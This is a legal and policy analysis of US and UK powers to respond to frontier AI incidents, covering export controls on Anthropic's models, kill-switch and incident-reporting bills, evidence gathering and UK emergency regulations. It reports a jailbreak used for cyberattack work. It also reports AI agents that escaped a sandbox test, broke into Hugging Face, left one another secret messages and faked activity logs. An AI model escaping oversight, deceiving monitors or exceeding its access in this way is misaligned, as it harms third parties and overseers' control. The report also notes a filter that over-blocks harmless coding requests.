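In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. It also trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

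Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's commitments therefore work much like licence conditions, though Congress has created no licence for models. They also cover models that did not exist when Lutnick sent his first letter.

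### The two provisions behind the letter

The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules under that Act, and lets Commerce notify a company that it needs a licence for an item that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

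The ECRA provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had no interagency review and needed none. "Is informed" letters in general may not need that review, but to rely on this provision, the government would still have to show when it identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology.

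The EAR provision concerns a few countries' intelligence services, while the letter covered every foreign national, including, for example, a Canadian living in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has normally used such letters to block sales to particular customers, such as sales of chip-making equipment to certain Chinese companies. Mayer Brown accepts that public facts support the worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

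The government's general position is easier to defend. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern technology with both civil and military uses, such as frontier models. Even if that is right, Commerce still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

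### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Model weights are the clearest candidate for a controlled technology. The Biden administration put some weights under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. But Fable 5's weights never leave the servers that Anthropic uses, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users. The June letter instead applied to the models themselves and treated remote access as an export.

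Commerce needed the "deemed export" rule to cover foreign nationals inside the United States. The rule treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows a Chinese colleague the blueprints for a controlled machine has exported them to China.

Unlike that colleague, a chatbot user does not see the model's weights, design or code, and only sends questions and receives answers. Harvard Law Review points out that, in a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

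Commerce's best reply is that distillation lets a foreign laboratory obtain some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations allow a similar risk with ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers write. Distillation also requires asking the model a very large number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit heavy users than to ban everyone.

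Commerce could argue instead that the model's answers are the export. The EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, and it avoids the dispute over "release", since a user plainly receives the answer. The argument would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking harmless ones too, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest. Whether it could show this depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

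Anthropic could also cite the exception for published software, which removes widely disseminated software from the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it is one of Anthropic's weaker ones. The exception requires that people be free to pass the software on, whereas Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without giving them a copy. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's strongest one, that using a model does not release its technology. If that is true, having many users does not publish the technology either. The exception would be much more useful to an American company that had put its weights online for anyone to download.

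### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would settle part of this dispute. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would extend export controls to foreign persons who access a controlled item over a network, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter to Anthropic. In August it was still in the Senate Banking Committee.

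Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency may already have. If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer need to stretch the meaning of "release". It would still have to show that the model was a controlled item, and it would gain no power over Americans.

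Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review later called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". One of Anthropic's customers has sued over the order.

### If Anthropic had known its users' nationality

If Anthropic had already verified every customer's nationality, it could have obeyed the letter by blocking foreign nationals and keeping Fable 5 running for US citizens and permanent residents. An American criminal who knew the jailbreak could have kept using it, as could a foreign criminal with a stolen American account. Anthropic would also have had to lock out its own foreign researchers, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem.

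The letter also covered any "transfer (in-country)", which in export law means a transfer within a single foreign country. Export law has no mechanism for stopping Americans in the United States from using an American product.

The worldwide withdrawal was therefore a side effect of Anthropic's customer records, and officials cannot count on it happening again. They could insist on near-perfect nationality checks, and a cautious developer might still close the model to everyone because civil penalties can apply to accidental exports. But a developer that fears such a letter now has a reason to verify its customers' nationality, which would make its model harder for officials to shut down.

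In case A, Commerce could send the same kind of letter and hope that the developer could not sort its users. The developer has already refused an informal request, so it would probably challenge the letter in court.

Export law would be even less useful in case B, where the models are still being tested and have no customers to cut off. The Commerce Department could bar foreign employees from working with the weights. That might slow the tests, but it would not stop a model that had already gotten into another company's systems.

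R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. A hosted model has such a chokepoint because every request passes through servers the developer controls, which is why the June letter took effect within hours.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

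The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition excludes a company's newest model. Fable 5 had been out for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived and had earned nothing the year before. The secretary could correct this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions by rule every year.

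The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
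- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary would first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order could require the company to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down, provided this was proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

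After a hearing, a company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned the minimum $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. The largest developers could afford to resist for longer, but the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

### Cases A and B under the bill

In case A, the model is doing what its users ask, without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own. The attackers, not the model, have got around the safeguards. The secretary's best argument would be that the developer did not intend the model to help with cyberattacks, but that argument would be enough only after the attacks had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The developer's refusal does not count as interference with a "lawful instruction", because officials have only made a request. The bill would therefore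 give officials no way to act before the attacks caused that much harm.

Case B has a different problem. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out both limits.

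The secretary could reply that the test ended when the models escaped. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. This reading is sensible because the exclusion presumably exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. Even on this reading, the bill would not cover the unreleased prototype unless the department also changed the definition of a covered company. A clearer bill would cover any system, released or not, that affects computers outside its developer's control.

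### Objections to a kill switch

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would decide but is less clear about when, because its condition of an unintended goal could cover a customer service agent that keeps issuing refunds nobody approved. Proportionality should stop a secretary from shutting down a frontier model over refunds, but the legal condition for an order would still be met.

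Another strong objection is that an order to withdraw one model could disable products at many hospitals and banks at once, because those products may all be built on it. The bill asks the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and options such as moving customers to an earlier version of the model, but only when writing the general rules. Congress could require the same consideration before each emergency order.

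Other critics doubt that the danger is real. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), compare the scenarios behind the bill to science fiction. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring and has argued that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. This is an argument against making companies build new shutdown technology, but the government would still need legal authority in case A, where the developer could switch the model off at any time and chooses not to.

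### Should a court decide first?

Anthropic has asked for a law of this kind, with more protection for developers. In its June statement, the company supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. In an essay published that month, chief executive Dario Amodei called for third-party assessments and safeguards against political favouritism. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

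Much depends on whether the developer or the government must go to court. Under H.R. 9917, the developer must shut off the model first and then challenge the order. A law could instead let the model stay on until the government proved to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring court approval need not cause much delay, because federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours, but such a strict standard of proof would be a greater obstacle. In case A, officials would have evidence of a jailbreak and some cyberattack work, but probably not of an imminent catastrophe, so the developer would be likely to win. The June order would almost certainly have failed the same test if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right.

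The Atlantic Council's proposal falls between these two approaches. Commerce would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and could act only on a written finding by CAISI. To issue an emergency order suspending public access, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which it would send to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

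An expiry date would improve H.R. 9917. But requiring ongoing harm would prevent officials from acting on a serious jailbreak before anyone had used it, which is when withdrawing a model does the most good. The Atlantic Council also recognises that if CAISI had this role, companies might stop voluntarily sharing models with it, because what they shared could lead to a shutdown.

### Prospects in Congress

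At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In September the Senate had blocked a related bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, which would have made developers install a way for humans to shut their systems down. Lieu wanted Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the new House. Democrats will also control the Senate from January, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass, and before the midterm elections he threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost.

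## Compelling logs, model weights and technical help

To contain an AI incident, officials first have to learn that it happened and what the model did. In the United States, prosecutors can usually get a company's records within days or weeks. It is much harder to make a developer report an incident, hand over a model or lend its engineers. In case B, officials would depend on the developer's goodwill for most of what they would need in the first 72 hours.

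| What officials want | Closest US power | Who holds it | Speed | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | State reporting laws, and a federal cyber reporting law not yet in force | State agencies and CISA | 72 hours to 15 days | Decide that the incident does not qualify |
| Records, such as logs | Subpoena or search warrant | Prosecutors, through a grand jury or a judge | Hours for a warrant, days or weeks for a subpoena | Ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand |
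| Model weights | Search warrant | Prosecutors, through a judge | Hours to obtain, longer to carry out | Ask a court to order their return, or claim compensation |
| Engineers' labour | Order under the All Writs Act | A federal judge, at prosecutors' request | Days, or months if the company fights | Argue that the burden is unreasonable |

### Who has to report an incident

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Neither duty applies yet, because CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the necessary rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under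 review on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

Even once it takes effect, the rule might not help much in case B. It will cover certain organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*, and the organisation that suffers an incident must report it. The company that the models broke into might therefore have to report, but the models' developer might not. The developer could also count as a victim. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models moved from machine to machine inside the company's research network before they reached the internet. But the Act covers only "substantial" incidents, and a developer could argue that this was not one.

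If CISA suspects that a covered company has failed to report an incident, it can request information and then issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. This process is too slow for the first days of a crisis.

State laws apply to AI developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

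None of the three laws clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth does not, but it applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also have done this outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

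In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Some 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings make deception much easier to show. The exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest requirement to meet is still higher catastrophic risk, because California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

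California officials thought the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener may be right, but SB 1047 also required an increased risk of very serious harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

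A report under these laws needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The normal schedule is every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials could use those summaries to decide which companies to watch, but they would arrive too late to help with an ongoing break-in.

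### The proposed federal duty to report

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would give developers of designated models seven days to report dangerous behaviour or capabilities to the secretary of commerce, and less time if serious harm was imminent or continuing. It would cover models that tried to get around their safeguards or gain unauthorised access to other systems, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

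The bill would probably have covered case B. It excludes behaviour in a test only if the test alone produced the behaviour, the developer designed the test to produce it, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would act similarly in normal use. Case B probably does not meet the second condition, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking only inside a closed environment.

To encourage candour, the bill would stop federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that sent it. Agencies could still use the report to respond to a danger, and prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence. The secretary could issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, fine a developer up to $2 million per day of violation. But the subpoenas are for checking whether a company has obeyed the reporting law, so they would be a weak basis for collecting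 logs to fight an attack.

The duty would start only after Commerce decides which models and developers to cover, which the bill gives it 180 days to do. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Another bill would set up only a voluntary scheme, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. A provision of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, would let California accept a federal duty in place of its own if Congress passed one that was strict enough.

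### Getting the logs

The law on logs depends on whose activity they record. In case A, officials want to know which customers used the jailbreak and what they asked the model to do. In case B, they want the developer's records of its own test.

Customers' records probably come under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, because a company that stores and processes customers' prompts fits the Act's definition of a "remote computing service" fairly well. The Act restricts what communication, storage and computing services can tell the government about their users. Prosecutors can get a customer's name, login times and payment details with a subpoena. For most other records that do not reveal what a customer wrote, they need a court order based on specific facts. For the contents of messages, they normally need a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the search will find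 evidence of a crime.

The Act's emergency exception lets a company hand over even the contents of messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. In case C, a cloud company could immediately give investigators the records of whoever rented the servers that the agents were using. But the exception only permits disclosure, so the company can refuse and wait for a warrant. It also has good reason to check who is asking, since hackers posing as police have used fake emergency requests to get customer data from large technology companies.

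While officials seek a court order, they can require a service covered by the Act to preserve the records it holds, and they don't need a judge's approval to do so. The service must keep the records for 90 days, and officials can renew the request for another 90.

In case B, the logs belong to the developer and contain no customer's messages, so the Stored Communications Act gives the developer little reason to withhold them. Federal prosecutors could demand the logs without probable cause by using a grand jury subpoena, which is issued on behalf of a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes. The developer could ask a judge to cancel the subpoena as unreasonable or oppressive, which might delay the handover by weeks.

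A search warrant is faster, because a judge can approve one by phone within hours. But it requires probable cause, and the main federal hacking law generally applies to people who gain access to a computer intentionally. While the attacker is unknown, investigators can easily argue that somebody has probably committed a crime. Once the developer explains that its models broke in during a test without being told to, agents know where to search, but the explanation could weaken their case for a warrant. They could still look for evidence that an employee knew about the break-in and let it continue.

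State attorneys general have been the most active so far. On 24 August, about a month after OpenAI's disclosure, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed it, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By mid-November he had sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). These are ordinary investigative powers. They help establish who was at fault, but they are a slow way to stop an attack.

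### Section 705 and the 2023 reporting duty

The government could use section 705 of the DPA to get records from a developer without a criminal investigation. The section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department has used it for years to survey industries that matter to defence. Wilful refusal carries the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

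President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they secured their training and weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

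The order did not make companies hand over weights or report incidents as they happened. Commerce began requiring reports by early 2024 and that September proposed a rule to collect them every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. The revocation ended the reporting programme but did not change section 705.

Critics said that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a question no court settled. Section 705 covers information "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. In their view, a president can use it to prepare for an order or a grant under the Act, but not to supervise an industry that the government has no plans to direct or fund. Supporters could answer that Commerce's industry surveys often lead to no order at all, and that the government cannot know what it might need from AI companies without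 asking. That is a good argument for a survey of computing capacity, but a less convincing one for permanent quarterly reports on safety tests, which look more like regulation.

In an emergency, the government's position would depend on how it planned to use the answers. Before placing a rated order in case C, Commerce might need to know which cloud companies had spare chips, and section 705 plainly covers that. In case B, officials would mainly want to know what went wrong. They could cite the protection of critical infrastructure, but the developer would ask which DPA programme the information was for.

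Section 705 of the DPA says that the power continues for two years after the Act ends, but the clause that sets the expiry date does not list section 705 among the parts that survive. If Congress let the Act lapse on 11 December, a company could use that inconsistency to resist a new demand.

### Taking the weights

Investigators would need the logs to find out what the model did at Hugging Face. The weights determine what a model can do, but they hold no record of what it did, because ordinary use does not change them. Officials would want the weights to test how dangerous the model was, or to make sure that nobody used it again.

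A search warrant can cover digital files, including any used to commit a crime, and agents usually copy such files rather than seize the computers. But a frontier model is a very large set of files, probably encrypted and spread over many machines, and running it takes specialised software and a lot of computing power. Without the developer's help, agents might spend days getting a copy they could not use. The developer could also ask a judge to order the copy's return. Even after agents copied the weights, the developer could keep running the model unless agents also took or locked the developer's own copies.

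The government has no obvious power to take model weights outside a criminal case. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property for defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. If the government took weights under some other law, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation". The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. The amount would be hard to set. A developer could keep selling its model after the government copied the weights, so it might lose little, but if the copy leaked, it could lose most of the model's value.

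The government generally does not have to pay for property it seizes as evidence. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused compensation to a drug wholesaler whose medicines had expired while prosecutors held them for a trial. A developer would therefore have a much weaker claim for compensation if agents copied its weights under a warrant.

Moving weights is dangerous because a government copy would give thieves a second target, perhaps a less well protected one. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. For most purposes, officials would do better to test the model on the developer's computers, under supervision. No general US law requires a developer to allow that, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and information about them.

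### Making engineers help

The developer's engineers may be the only people who can quickly explain the logs, find other machines the models reached and confirm that nothing is still running. A grand jury can make them testify about what they know, although they can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. Making them do new work is harder, and a rated order under the Defense Production Act would be a doubtful legal basis for it unless the developer already sold that kind of service.

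The closest existing power is in the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order that made New York Telephone help the FBI install devices that recorded dialled numbers. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavily the order burdened it and whether the FBI needed its help.

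The best-known dispute over the Act followed a December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, in which a married couple killed 14 people. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone and a warrant to search it but did not know the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off that protection and let the FBI try passcodes quickly.

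Apple refused and asked the judge to cancel the order. It estimated the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and argued that the software would put other customers at risk. It also said Congress had never given courts the power to demand such work, and that making a company write code was compelled speech. The government replied that the order concerned one phone and that Apple could easily afford the work. On 29 February, in a separate drug case, a magistrate judge in New York accepted much of Apple's argument about Congress. On 28 March, 41 days after the California order, the government withdrew because somebody else had helped the FBI get into the phone. No higher court ruled on either case.

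In case B, the government would have a better argument than it had against Apple. Apple had only made the phone, whereas the developer's models broke into another company while the developer's own staff were testing them. Explaining existing logs is also a much lighter burden than writing new software. The argument would weaken if officials wanted the engineers to retrain the model or build a tool to hunt for copies of it across the internet. A court can also use the Act only to support powers it already has, so officials would first need something like a valid search warrant, which would raise the difficulty over criminal intent.

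### Case B, hour by hour

Suppose the victim detects the break-in at hour 0 and the developer recognises its own models a day later. That is faster than in July, when OpenAI took days to recognise its models. The timeline uses the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Hour | What happens | What the government can require | What depends on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The victim finds the intruder and shuts it out | Nothing, because CIRCIA's reporting duty is not in force | The victim calls the FBI |
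| 6 | The FBI tries to identify the attacker | Service providers must preserve records and answer subpoenas for account details | The victim shares its own logs at once |
| 24 | The developer realises that its models did it | Probably nothing, because state laws may not cover the incident and normally allow days to report | The developer tells the victim and the FBI, and stops the test |
| 30 | Investigators want the test logs | A grand jury subpoena, with days to answer, or a warrant if a judge finds probable cause | The developer hands them over that day |
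| 48 | Officials want to test the model | A warrant to copy the weights, on the same condition | The developer offers supervised tests on its own computers |
| 60 | Officials want to know whether the models reached anyone else | Testimony, or an All Writs Act order that the developer can contest | Engineers search the logs and explain them |
| 72 | The victim's deadline under CIRCIA would pass, if the rule were in force and covered it | Still no federal report from the developer | The developer publishes an account |

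The greatest weakness is at hour 24, because subpoenas and warrants are useful only if investigators know whom to send them to. If the developer stayed silent, investigators could spend weeks tracing stolen accounts. H.R. 9477 would require a report, but its normal seven-day deadline falls after this timeline ends. A short notice within 24 hours, with details to follow, would help responders more and take the developer little time to write.

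OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement. But the company gave METR and Redwood Research records for only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the security failures. A grand jury could have demanded the records from May and questioned OpenAI's staff under oath about both subjects.

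## The UK definition of an emergency and ministers' powers over AI

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (CCA) lets British ministers write the law they need in an emergency, for up to 30 days at a time, whereas American officials have to find an existing statute that fits an AI incident. If case C happened in Britain, ministers could make emergency regulations within hours and use them to close a British data centre, but not to switch off a model running in California. No government has used Part 2, and in 2026 some MPs and peers tried to create a narrower power designed for AI.

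### What counts as an emergency

The CCA defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment, or the security of the United Kingdom. The event can happen inside or outside the country.

Human welfare matters most for AI. An event threatens it only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of these harms:

- loss of life
- illness or injury
- homelessness
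- damage to property
- disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of a system of communication
- disruption of transport facilities
- disruption of health services

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the list is closed. A minister can add the disruption of another supply or service by order, but both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft first. The power would therefore be much more useful for preparing for a crisis than for responding to one.

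An event counts as a threat to the environment only if it may contaminate land, water or air with biological, chemical or radioactive matter, or disrupt or destroy plant or animal life. AI agents could cause such harm by opening the valves at a chemical works, but most AI incidents could not.

Damage to security counts as an emergency only if it comes from war or terrorism. The CCA uses the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000, which includes action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. The action must also aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. AI agents acting without human direction have no such cause, so officials who did not know who was behind an attack would do better to rely on the harm to human welfare.

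### Cases A, C and E under the definition

Suppose the agents in case C disrupt British hospitals, water companies and payment systems. Health services, water and money are all on the list, so this is an emergency once the damage is serious. Unlike a major disaster under the US Stafford Act, a UK emergency doesn't require a fire, flood or explosion. It also doesn't require a culprit. Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 short guide* explains that the definition "focuses on the consequences".

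Case A is harder because a jailbreak is not itself one of the listed harms. But ministers can act before damage occurs, since an emergency includes an event that threatens damage, and they can make regulations when one is "about to occur". If the intelligence agencies learned that attackers were using the jailbroken model to get into hospital networks, ministers could call that an emergency before any hospital lost its records. If officials knew only that outsiders had used the model for some kind of cyberattack work, they would struggle to show a threat of serious damage.

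The crash in case E is probably not an emergency. Investors lose a great deal, but financial loss is not on the list. A fall in share prices does not damage property in the ordinary sense, and the supply of money continues because people can still withdraw cash and pay for things. The answer would change if the losses stopped banks from making payments.

Elsewhere, the CCA lets ministers use emergency regulations to protect or restore "the activities of banks or other financial institutions". But they can do so only once there is an emergency, and this provision does not make a financial crisis one. Ministers could therefore support the banks during case C, but they could not use the CCA to halt share trading in case E.

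### Who makes the regulations, and when

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order made on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations instead. The regulations open with a statement that identifies the emergency and declares that the legal conditions are met, and there is no separate declaration of emergency.

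Three conditions must be met: an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; new legal provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect of it; and the need for that provision is urgent.

Part 2 is worded more permissively than lawyers often suggest when they describe it as a last resort for when existing law is inadequate. Ministers do not have to prove that no other law would work. New provision can count as necessary if existing law might not be effective enough, if relying on it would risk serious delay, or if ministers cannot find out whether it applies without risking serious delay.

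That last ground could be very useful in an AI crisis, because doubt about whether existing law covers a model can help to justify new regulations in Britain. In the United States, doubt about whether the Defense Production Act or export law covers a model gives officials a reason to hesitate and the developer a reason to sue.

Parliament gets involved quickly. If a minister makes regulations on a Monday in August, while both Houses are away until September, the Speakers must bring the Houses back by Friday. If the minister lays the regulations before Parliament on Tuesday, they lapse at the end of the following Monday unless both Houses have approved them. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. The Houses can also amend or cancel the regulations at any time if both agree.

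Ministers must consult the devolved governments about regulations that affect Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, unless the matter is too urgent.

### What the regulations can order

Emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could, subject to a few limits. They can ban specified activities, take or destroy property, override other statutes and let a named official issue orders, even spoken ones. They can also provide for the use of the armed forces and require people to carry out duties.

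Emergency regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the CCA. Each measure must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency. A new offence can carry at most three months in prison and a fine at level 5 of the standard scale, which was £5,000 when Parliament passed the CCA. That fine would not deter a large AI company, but the regulations could also let officials enter a building and disconnect the machines.

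Courts can strike down the regulations because they count as secondary legislation for human rights purposes, even where they change an Act of Parliament. Ministers must have regard to the importance of keeping Parliament and the senior courts able to hear challenges.

**Closing a data centre.** Suppose investigators in case C find that the agents are running in a data centre west of London. Ministers could make regulations requiring the operator to cut off the customer whose account the agents are using, or to close the site. Cutting off one customer would be easier to defend as proportionate. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in June 2026 that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 per cent of the UK's public cloud market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Closing one of either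 company's large sites might take systems offline at some of the hospitals the regulations were meant to protect.

The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make regulations to take property without compensation. But the regulations must be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions, so ministers would probably pay an operator that had done nothing wrong.

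**Stopping a US company from serving Britain.** Ministers could ban a company from supplying a named model to people in the UK, and a company with British staff, offices and customers would probably comply. If it refused, ministers could order British businesses to stop using the service and British internet providers to block it, though some people would get around the block. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, courts can already order internet providers to block services that break the Act's rules.

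Ministers could not make the company switch the model off for users outside Britain. The CCA applies to emergencies that start abroad, but it does not extend ministers' orders abroad. If the agents in case C were attacking British hospitals from servers in Oregon, a ban on sales to British customers would not stop them. Ministers would have to ask the US government for help or have networks in Britain block the traffic.

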